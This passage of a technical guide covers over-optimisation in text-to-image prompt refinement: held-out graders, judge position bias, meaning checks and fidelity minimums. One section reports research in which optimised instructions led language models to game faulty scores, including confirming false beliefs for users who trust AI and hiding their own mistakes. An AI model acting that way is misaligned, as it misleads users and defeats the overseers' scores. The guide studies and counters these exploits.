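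Bhatnagar attributes this to how the selected pictures were chosen. InternVL had ranked each of them above 15 others, so the wrong ones tended to have faults that a vision-language model misses. Using a larger judge did not solve the problem, and neither did using Idefics3, which comes from a different family. In a second human check with newly drawn pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B with a stricter pass threshold still passed 40.0% of the wrong selected pictures, compared with 5.6% of the wrong ones from reinforcement learning.

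The same effect could create a false gain in prompt refinement, where the winning prompt has gone through selection and the original has not. Suppose 70% of the pictures are correct both before and after refinement. A judge with Qwen3-VL-8B's error rates would pass 72.1% before and 76.9% after, a false gain of 4.8 points. The error rate for unselected pictures comes from the model trained with reinforcement learning, so the size of the gain is only illustrative.

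The object detector erred in the other direction, exaggerating the advantage of reinforcement learning. It missed more of the correct selected pictures, mainly because of its colour check. It worked much like the detector that supplied the training score, and both used the same colour classifier. Replacing that classifier with one trained elsewhere removed only part of the imbalance.

A held-out grader should therefore work by a different method from the grader in the loop. If the loop uses yes/no questions, an object detector is a better check on counts and positions than a second question-answering model, and if the loop uses a detector, yes/no questions are the better check. If the loop uses a preference model, yes/no questions can reveal lost content, but people still need to judge how the images look. By this standard, replacing GPT-6 Luna with Gemini is a fairly weak check, and the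 75% may be too high.

A longer search doesn't always harm the result, even with shared blind spots. Bhatnagar found little sign of a decline with up to 32 pictures per prompt. Accuracy peaked at 20 pictures only for prompts with objects unfamiliar to the reward, and by 32 it had fallen just 0.6 points. These figures come from the detector and Qwen3-VL-8B together, not from people.

#### Testing the grader on selected pictures

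A grader can also look safer in a test on ordinary pictures than it is in a search. In *Calibrate What You SHIP*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied systems that search for a good picture and release it only if its score passes a threshold. In a test with 16 candidates per prompt, the released pictures had an error risk of 0.310 when the threshold was set using individual candidates. When the researchers instead set it by running the complete search on separate prompts and having an independent judge check the pictures it released, the risk fell to 0.162.

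A stricter threshold can also mean that fewer prompts get a picture. Operators of a refinement loop should test a grader on the winning pictures from earlier runs, because they will rely on the scores of winning pictures.

#### Comparing two pictures directly

A held-out vision-language model can also choose between the old and new pictures, which avoids the problem of different scales. But the order of the pictures can affect its choice. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had models pick the best of three or four pictures for 300 prompts about everyday life in different cultures, then compared their picks with human ratings.

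Qwen3-VL-4B picked the first picture in 49% of calls, compared with 28% expected by chance. Showing the same pictures in three different orders changed its choice for 60% of prompts. When the choice stayed the same in all three orders, the chosen picture's human rating was 0.141 above the candidates' average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the other prompts, its original choice was 0.030 below average.

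Requiring agreement with a second, weaker model did not help. On prompts where both models chose the same picture, it was 0.060 below average, probably because both favoured the pictures that came first. An 8-billion-parameter model showed almost no position bias, and requiring it to choose the same picture when the order changed mostly discarded good choices.

When a model compares two pictures, asking it again with the order swapped takes little extra compute. If it picks a different picture the second time, an operator can count the comparison as a tie and record how often this happens. A model that often changes its answer is a poor judge for the task.

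### A judge that compares the two prompts

A language model can compare the rewritten prompt with the original without using any images. Kim and colleagues used this approach to check for drift in five kinds of content. For each grader, they compared 64 original prompts with the rewrites from each method. The table gives the share of rewrites that drifted when DSG was the grader.

| Method | Style | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Relations |
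|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptist | 7.8% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| PAG | 15.6% | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 31.3% |
| OPT2I | 0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Paraphrases without feedback | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RATTPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PAG lost or contradicted a requested object in 24 of the 64 prompts (37.5%). With ImageReward as the grader and a different set of prompts, the highest rate for any method was 6.3%, for attributes that PAG lost or contradicted. RATTPO again had no losses or contradictions.

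These zeros depend on the judge's instructions, which exclude compatible additions and excuse some omissions. The judge must not report a changed count "merely because the optimized prompt omits a count word", and it must accept a missing relation if the new prompt leaves that relation plausible.

These rules would allow a rewrite to shorten "three cats" to "cats". They would probably also allow two rewrites from the 2025 version that drifted by contradicting the original prompt. One dropped some of the numbers from the list of objects, and the other moved the wallet into the person's hand.

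Excluding additions matters even more for RATTPO, because its 2026 hints encourage them. Each hint must tell the rewriter to add concrete details about a specific aspect of the picture that the original prompt leaves open or could describe more fully.

The result shows that open contradictions are rare in RATTPO's rewrites and much rarer than in PAG's. Even with no cases in 64 prompts, the true rate could be as high as about 4.6% (at 95% confidence). A difference of one prompt, such as the 1.6% for OPT2I, is too small to rank the methods. The zeros also don't show how much unrequested content RATTPO adds or whether the image model drew what the prompt described.

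An operator can make this check more useful by asking the language model for three lists:

- requested details that the rewrite removed or contradicted
- requested details that it made vaguer, such as a missing number
- details that it added, with a note on whether the request already implied them

The judge is also worth testing on prompts with known changes. For example, the operator could delete a number from ten prompts, add a sunset to ten others, and count how many of the 20 changes the judge finds.

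### People who see the request and both pictures

Human ratings are the most expensive check and the closest to the real goal. Raters should see the original prompt and a picture from each version of it, in random order, without being told which version produced which picture. They should not see the rewritten prompt, because they might treat its additions as part of the request.

The user who wrote the prompt is the best judge, because only they know whether they meant the snails' dinner to be sad or funny. Other people can check whether the image matches the prompt's explicit details, but they have to guess what else the user intended.

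Bhatnagar's procedure is a good model for checking the content. It split each prompt into short statements, such as "there is a laptop" and "the laptop is green", and a labeller marked each one true or false. The same person judged both pictures for a prompt, so a strict labeller affected both methods equally. Written rules covered unclear cases, such as an object with two colours. In the first human check, two labellers agreed on 98 of 100 pictures.

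Like DSG, such a list misses things added to the picture. A refinement check therefore needs two more questions: whether the picture contains anything the person would not want, and which picture they would rather receive for this request. Asking only which picture looks better would reward polish, as it does in the training data for preference models.

Small human checks can easily miss a real difference. On 80 prompts, Bhatnagar found a gap of 1.3 points between best-of-16 and reinforcement learning, with a 95% interval from 8.8 points behind to 6.3 ahead. The full set of 398 prompts gave a gap of 5.5 points, with an interval from 10.3 to 0.8 points behind. The second check, planned before its images were generated, found a gap of 6.5 points.

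The average also combined two very different results. On prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, the selected pictures were 37 points behind. On all other prompts, they were 2 points ahead, which could be chance. A human check of many refinement runs should therefore report results separately for each kind of request.

For a single run, ten pairs of pictures can reveal only a strong preference. If the two prompts were equally good, one of them would still win at least eight of the ten comparisons about 11% of the time, and at least nine about 2% of the time.

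### Checklist for one run

The combination of results helps to identify the problem.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gain disappears on fresh noise | The search selected a lucky score |
| The overall score rises and accuracy falls | The rewrite gave up part of the request for polish or mood |
| The optimised score rises and the held-out score stalls or falls | The rewrite exploits a fault specific to the grader, or the two graders measure different qualities |
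| Both scores rise, but the user prefers the original picture | The graders share a blind spot, or neither penalises the additions |
| Both scores rise and the user prefers the new picture | The rewrite is a real improvement for this request |

1. Before the run, set aside ten noise samples and choose a held-out grader that works differently from the one in the loop.
2. Save the original prompt and the best prompt after rounds 1, 5, 10 and 20.
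3. Draw all five prompts with the reserved noise, and report these scores instead of the ones from the search.
4. Compare the sub-scores, and investigate any fall in accuracy even if the total has risen.
5. Score the same pictures with the held-out grader, and note the round after which its score stops rising.
6. List what the winning prompt removed, made vaguer or added, and read the list against the original prompt.
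7. Show the user the original prompt and ten pairs of pictures in random order, and ask which they would rather receive and whether either contains anything unwanted.
8. If the checks disagree, look at the pictures before trusting any of the scores.

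## Keeping the rewrite close to the request

An operator can make over-optimisation less likely by restricting the rewriter, correcting the score, shortening the search, or editing the resulting prompts and hints. Researchers have tested most of these remedies in training image models but only a few in prompt refinement, so the evidence only partly applies here.

### Limits on the wording

A program can easily enforce a word limit, but a word limit doesn't measure changes in meaning. "One person and three cats" has five words, and adding "cinematic portrait, 8k resolution" makes nine, so even a limit of twice the original length would allow these tags. A limit tied to the original length still restricts rewrites of short requests more than RATTPO's fixed limit does. However, it may also rule out the longer descriptions that some pictures need before the image model gets them right.

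Mañas and colleagues told their rewriter to prefer substitutions to additions, but the effect of this instruction alone is unknown. Substitution has its own risk, because it removes the user's words. One substitution moved the wallet from "in front of" a person to the person's hand.

A safer rule is to protect the words that specify what the user asked for, such as objects, numbers, colours and positions, and let the rewriter change only the rest. A program can check that "three" and "cats" are still in the prompt, although it may miss cases where a number now applies to a different object. To correct a single mistake, the slotted template limits the comparison to one phrase. No study has measured how well protecting words limits drift in a search.

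### Leaving a clear prompt alone

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a technical report on an open family of image models, argues that a rewriter should be "a translator, not an enhancer". If a prompt is already clear, complete and free of conflicts, the rewriter should return it essentially unchanged. It should make changes when a request is ambiguous or needs some reasoning, such as "draw the result of 7 × 8". According to the report, "rewriting can only help and never hurt" under this rule.

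That guarantee holds only if the rewriter recognises clear prompts and interprets unclear ones as the user would. The slogan also makes the line between translating and enhancing sound clearer than it is. In the report's main example, the rewriter adds a dark navy chalkboard background, a book, a shopping cart and a rocket to the request "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster". A poster needs some content, so most of this may be welcome, but a teacher who wanted a white page to print would have to remove the chalkboard.

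Scores with and without the reasoning rewriter also suggest that it does some enhancing. On the English prompts of Qwen-Image-Bench, a recent benchmark, it raised the base model's scores from 47.5 to 56.2 for creativity and from 52.6 to 55.6 for matching the prompt. These results support the rewriter as a whole, but *Boogu-Image-0.1* does not test the rule separately or count how often the rewriter leaves a clear prompt unchanged.

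A clear prompt can still produce a wrong picture, as "four brown monkeys" did, so it makes sense for a refinement loop to start by generating and scoring pictures from the original prompt. If they already contain everything requested and the user hasn't asked for a better look, the loop can return the prompt unchanged. This check takes ten pictures and can avoid generating the other 1,600.

### Rejecting rewrites that change the meaning

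Kim and colleagues used a language model to check for changes in meaning after the search. The same kind of check could run on every rewrite before the image model draws it. Each rejection would take one short call to a language model and avoid generating ten pictures. Rejected rewrites should also stay out of the history, so that the rewriter doesn't imitate them.

The check needs stricter instructions than the ones Kim and colleagues used, which allow compatible additions and some missing numbers. It should reject any rewrite that contradicts the request or omits a detail from it. It should limit additions, for example to one new detail that the request doesn't imply, because a ban would also block useful clarifications.

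A fairly accurate check can still let through a winning prompt that contradicts the request. If 32 of 160 rewrites contradict the request and the check catches 90% of them, about three remain, and one of these may well win if the contradiction raises its score. The winning prompt therefore needs a second check, preferably by a person. None of the prompt searches described here has tested rejecting rewrites in this way, so the case for doing so is based on judgement.

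### Calibrating the score against contrasting prompts

Even a rewrite with the right meaning can win because the grader rewards general polish. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* offers a correction called TextNorm. It compares a picture's score for the original prompt with its scores for similar prompts that mean something else:

calibrated score = e^( r(p₀)/τ ) / ( e^( r(p₀)/τ ) + Σ e^( r(pⱼ)/τ ) )

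- r(p₀) is the grader's score for the picture with the original prompt as the reference.
- r(pⱼ) is its score for the same picture with contrasting prompt j as the reference, and Σ adds up these terms over all the contrasting prompts.
- τ controls how strongly differences between the scores count.

Suppose the user asks for "three cats", and the contrasting prompts are "two cats" and "four cats". The table uses invented scores and τ = 1.

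| Picture | Score for "three cats" | Score for "two cats" | Score for "four cats" | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with three cats | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.58 |
| Glossy, with two cats | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

The glossy picture gets the higher ordinary score, but the one with three cats gets the higher calibrated score. If gloss adds the same amount to a picture's score for every prompt, it cancels out of the fraction and doesn't affect the calibrated score. This helps against style tags, but it also means that a picture can't score higher for looking better.

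The researchers tested the method on 27,500 pictures that people had labelled as matching or not matching their prompts. They measured how often a matching picture scored above a non-matching one, where guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.764 |
| PickScore, calibrated with random prompts | 0.641 |
| PickScore, calibrated with contrasts written by a language model | 0.780 |
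| The same, combined with a second grader | 0.822 |

The choice of contrasting prompts matters a lot, since random ones made the score worse. Most of the improvement came from the last step, which combined PickScore with ImageReward. This step averages the two calibrated scores and subtracts their variance to penalise disagreement. Calibrated scores of 0.9 and 0.3 therefore give 0.6 − 0.09 = 0.51, while two scores of 0.6 give 0.6.

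The researchers then trained image models on the calibrated score and had people compare the results. With a mild form of training, the pictures won about twice as often as they lost on matching the prompt, and their quality was about the same or slightly better. Reinforcement learning improved the match more but lowered picture quality. The researchers suspect this happened because they had tuned TextNorm on labels that were mainly about the match.

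TextNorm also helped choose the best of several pictures, but the study did not test it on rewritten prompts. In a refinement loop, the contrasting prompts should be variants of the original prompt, and the same set can be used for the whole run. The main drawback is that each picture needs several scores instead of one, but this adds little time with a fast grader such as PickScore.

An operator could also try contrast prompts that include likely additions, such as "three cats, cinematic portrait", though this is untested. A picture with a strong cinematic look should score well for that prompt, which would lower its calibrated score for plain "three cats".

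### Several graders and a penalty for artifacts

Combining graders helps only if one of them penalises the fault that another rewards. Hong and colleagues trained an image model, Janus-Pro, on different scores and checked how each choice affected the others. Training on HPS, the preference model, produced vivid, over-saturated pictures that followed the prompt less well. Training on an object detector produced simple scenes centred on the objects that scored lower on looks. Using both gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the pictures still looked over-saturated.

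Training on each of the scores also produced artifacts, visible faults such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body that merged into a bear's head. To test whether the graders could detect these faults, the researchers made 202 pairs, each with one clean picture and one with artifacts. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 53% of pairs, and the aesthetic predictor did so in 42%. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. Averaging these graders' scores would not have produced a reliable check for artifacts.

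The researchers therefore added a grader called ArtifactReward. It uses a vision-language model to check whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The researchers needed only about 200 labelled pictures to improve the wording of the question automatically. ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 80% of pairs.

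The next table shows the results when they used it to train the larger version of Janus-Pro, which has 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the pictures from 0 to 1.

| Training score | Match to the prompt | Realism | Looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |
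| HPS, object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.478 | 0.647 | 0.588 |

Training with HPS alone made the pictures prettier but less realistic and less faithful to the request. Adding the object detector reversed both losses in these ratings, so "partly effective" may understate how well the combination worked, although the artifacts remained. Adding ArtifactReward then raised realism from 0.570 to 0.647, left faithfulness unchanged and lowered the rating for looks from 0.676 to 0.588. The researchers attribute the drop in looks to less exaggerated colour, a change many users would accept.

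These results come from training an image model, but crowded prompts may also lead to merged or duplicated objects. An artifact penalty would help with those cases but would not remove an unrequested sunset. In their example instruction, Hong and colleagues tell the grader to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

### A minimum for fidelity

Refinement loops usually add the graders' scores together, so a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. Suppose a loop gives equal weight to fidelity, measured with the counting rule, and beauty, measured from 0 to 1. The user asks for "one person and three cats".

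| Picture | Fidelity | Beauty | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with everything requested | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Slightly better lit, with everything requested | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Cinematic, with three cats and no person | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

The weighted sum selects the picture without the person because its higher beauty score makes up for the missing half of its fidelity score. A minimum fidelity score of 1.00 excludes this picture, however beautiful it is. The loop then picks the more beautiful of the other two, so beauty still affects the choice among pictures that meet the request.

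Giving fidelity more weight only increases the gain in beauty needed to outweigh a loss of fidelity. With a weight of 0.7, the picture without the person loses, but a gain of 0.59 in beauty would still outweigh one wrong count, which lowers fidelity by 0.25. Promptist's relevance term has a threshold, but a higher aesthetic score can make up for a picture falling below it.

The minimum fidelity score has to allow for noise. Few prompts will produce ten perfect pictures out of ten, so requiring an average of 1.00 could reject every candidate. A workable rule is that a rewrite must average at least as high on fidelity as the original prompt does with the same noise samples. If no rewrite does, the loop returns the original. A user who cares most about one item, such as the number of cats, can set a separate minimum for it.

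The arithmetic is certain, but whether a minimum helps in a real loop is a matter of judgement, since no study compares it with a weighted sum in prompt refinement. A minimum also doesn't penalise additions unless the fidelity grader's questions cover them.

Weighted sums can also slow training, as He, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *GARDO*. They trained an image model to draw legible text, with a weight of 0.8 on text accuracy and 0.1 each on the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. Accuracy improved much more slowly than when they trained on accuracy alone. A minimum might slow progress too, if it rejects many candidates.

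### Ending the search earlier

The simplest way to reduce optimisation is to score fewer rewrites. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* shows how the number of candidates affects the result by selecting the best of 16, 64 and 256 pictures made from the same prompt. With BLIP-2, a grader that agreed poorly with people, the selected pictures got worse as the number of candidates grew. Better graders usually gave better results, but ImageReward sometimes chose pictures with objects only partly visible. These are published examples, so they show that choosing from more pictures can hurt but not how often it does.

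Longer training can also do harm even when other safeguards are in place. He and colleagues trained a model on text accuracy with their own safeguards for 600 steps and then for 1,400. Accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but the GenEval score fell from 0.65 to 0.60 and the HPSv3 score from 9.75 to 9.51.

Stopping very early also has a drawback. In tests by Kim and colleagues, RATTPO became more efficient than the other general-purpose methods only after the first few rounds. A budget of 40, or five rounds of eight, is a reasonable starting point for a simple request, but that number is a judgement.

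A held-out grader is a better guide to when to stop than a fixed number of rounds. After each round, it scores the best prompt so far on reserved noise samples. If the score hasn't risen for three rounds, the loop stops and returns the prompt with the highest held-out score. The evidence for this rule comes from *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, where the held-out score stalled or fell late in an image model's training. Nobody appears to have tested the rule in prompt refinement.

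If a held-out grader is used to choose the round, its score for the winner will be slightly too high, because the winner was selected on that score. The final check therefore needs images generated from fresh noise and judged by either a third grader or a person.

### Penalties for distance from the start

Another approach lets the search continue but lowers the score as it moves away from its starting point. For a trained model, the usual version is the KL penalty. According to He and colleagues, this penalty has two drawbacks. The starting model is rarely the best one, so the penalty slows learning even when the model is improving. It also discourages solutions that the starting model would hardly ever produce.

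The next table shows their results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained on the GenEval score. The two models in the middle rows differ only in the penalty.

| Training | GenEval score | HPSv3 (held out) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Penalty on every picture | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The ordinary penalty prevented the fall in HPSv3 but reduced the GenEval gain by 0.13 after the same number of steps. GARDO kept the full GenEval gain and prevented most of the fall in HPSv3. Its HPSv3 score was still below the untrained model's, so someone who cares most about general quality could reasonably prefer the ordinary penalty.

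GARDO applies the penalty to only about 10% of the pictures, the ones whose high score looks least trustworthy. For each picture, it calculates the share of the batch that the picture beats on the training score, then subtracts the average share it beats on two other graders' scores. A picture that beats 90% of the batch on the training score but an average of only 20% on the others gets 0.7 and is likely to receive the penalty. GARDO also periodically moves the starting point to the current model and gives extra credit to good pictures that differ from the rest.

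A prompt search could measure a rewrite's distance from the original prompt by counting changed words or comparing the two prompts' text vectors. Unlike Promptist's KL penalty, a penalty on this distance would count style tags, but it would also penalise useful clarifications. A word count would penalise adding "separate" and "melancholic" equally, although "separate" makes the raccoon's cane and bag clearer and "melancholic" changes the mood of the snails' dinner.

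GARDO's selective approach suggests a way to use several graders to reduce the number of strict checks. An operator could rank the rewrites by each grader and apply the strictest meaning check only where the rankings disagree most. This would miss any fault that all the graders reward, such as general polish, and it has not been tested for prompts.

### Does changing only the prompt prevent reward hacking?

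Lee and Ye (2025) argue in *Plug-and-Play Prompt Refinement via Latent Feedback for Diffusion Model Alignment* that prompts may act as a buffer against reward hacking because the image model's weights stay fixed. They trained a vision-language model to rewrite the prompt up to five times while a single picture is being generated. During training, the rewriter receives the original prompt and an estimate of the unfinished picture. The paper appeared at CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference, under the title *PromptLoop*.

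They compared it with ReFL, a method that changes the image model's weights. Both methods optimised ImageReward, and neither was trained on the measures in the other two columns. The last column is a vision-language model's combined rating of fidelity and looks.

| Image model | Method | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | None | 0.724 | 0.281 | 0.735 |
| SDXL | ReFL | 1.012 | 0.274 | 0.715 |
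| SDXL | PromptLoop | 1.095 | 0.281 | 0.764 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 0.082 | 0.268 | 0.675 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ReFL | 0.625 | 0.275 | 0.691 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PromptLoop | 0.632 | 0.270 | 0.725 |

With SDXL, changing the weights lowered both held-out scores, while changing the prompts did not. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, ReFL raised HPSv2 more than PromptLoop did. These results are mixed, and Lee and Ye base much of their claim on example pictures in which ReFL seems to exploit ImageReward. They acknowledge that common scores did not clearly reflect this damage. They also trained the rewriter from the same model that gave the ratings, so that model may share the rewriter's biases.

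Keeping the image model fixed may prevent the worst damage, but the rewrite can still add details the user didn't request. In the diagram of the method, "A photo of cat" becomes a close-up of a black and white cat with bright green eyes and a soft, blurry background. Lee and Ye also measured whether rewrites kept the content of the original and found little loss. But they used recall measures, which count what remains of the original prompt and don't penalise additions.

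In another experiment, they targeted additions directly by training the rewriter on a combined score that included a vision-language grader told to penalise anything not requested in the prompt, such as decorations and extra backgrounds. They also told the rewriter to make minimal changes and, if possible, none.

The instruction alone was not enough. Before training, the rewriter lowered the GenEval score of SDXL-turbo, a faster version of SDXL, from 0.545 to 0.521. After training with the combined score, GenEval was 0.548, practically the same as without rewriting, while ImageReward rose from 0.777 to 0.852. This is encouraging evidence from prompt rewriting, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty or show how many additions remained. The penalty is easy to try in any loop that uses a rubric.

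### Reading and editing the prompts and hints

One clear advantage of prompt refinement over training an image model is that people can read what the search has changed. Biddulph and Carroll studied how useful this readability is with language models. They used GEPA, a program in which a language model repeatedly improves written instructions based on example answers and their scores. For comparison, they trained models on the same scores with reinforcement learning.

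Three tasks had deliberately faulty scores. The first rewarded the model for following misleading hints in multiple-choice questions. The second rewarded it for agreeing with false beliefs, but only when the user tended to trust AI advice. In the third, the model had to build chains of words and criticise its own work, and it could score higher by hiding its mistakes.

When GEPA's instructions led a model to exploit the score frequently, the instructions described the exploit in a clear majority of cases. Models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. In the task about false beliefs, the optimised instructions told the model to sort users into sceptics and believers and to confirm the believers' suspicions.

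Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the exploitative parts of the instructions. The faulty score generally fell, the true score rose, and the model exploited the fault less often. The useful advice stayed. The researchers also shortened the instructions by removing parts that didn't help the score, much as the deletion test does for image prompts.

The method has several limits:

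- On two of the three tasks, no set of instructions scored as high as reinforcement learning.
- If a model already exploits the score without being told to, the instructions may not mention it.
- Harmless-looking remnants can keep part of the effect. An instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" still tended to make the model confirm false beliefs.

The last point matters for image prompts because an image model can respond to a phrase in ways that its wording doesn't suggest. For example, a reader needs a deletion test to find out what "artstation" does in a prompt. An image prompt also contains no explanation of why the search added a word.

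Hints are closer to the instructions in this study because they state in plain language what seems to raise the score. The phoenix hint recommended Artgerm and Rutkowski. An operator who reads that line after the first round can delete it before it affects the next eight rewrites, and can remove prompts with those names from the examples. RATTPO's ban on prescriptive hints automates part of this filtering.

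A person can read every hint from a 20-round run in a few minutes, but a service with thousands of users can't do this for each prompt. It could have a language model flag suspicious hints, and have people read a sample and any phrase that recurs across unrelated requests.

### A recommended order

The table below starts with measures that preserve the request and need few resources. Later ones need more graders, more computing time or more tuning. "Evidence" means that a study tested the measure or something close to it, and the last column shows where.

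| Step | Measure | Basis | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score the original prompt first and keep it if the pictures already meet the request | Judgement | The design rule in Boogu-Image |
| 2 | Protect the user's objects, numbers, colours and positions, and limit the length relative to the original | Judgement | Examples of drift |
| 3 | Reject rewrites that fail a meaning check before drawing them | Judgement | Meaning checks that researchers ran after a search |
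| 4 | Set a minimum for fidelity and compare looks only among rewrites that reach it | Judgement | Arithmetic |
| 5 | Penalise unrequested content in the rubric | Some evidence | PromptLoop's combined score, without a separate test of the penalty |
| 6 | Read the hints during the run and the winning prompt at the end, and delete what doesn't serve the request | Evidence | Instructions for language models |
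| 7 | Stop when a held-out grader stops rising | Evidence for the pattern, judgement for the rule | Training of image models |
| 8 | Calibrate a preference model with contrasting prompts and combine it with a different grader | Evidence | Choosing among pictures and training image models |
| 9 | Add an artifact penalty if the pictures contain distorted or duplicated objects | Evidence | Training of image models |
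| 10 | Add a distance penalty if the wording still wanders | Evidence for trained models, judgement for prompt searches | Training of image models |
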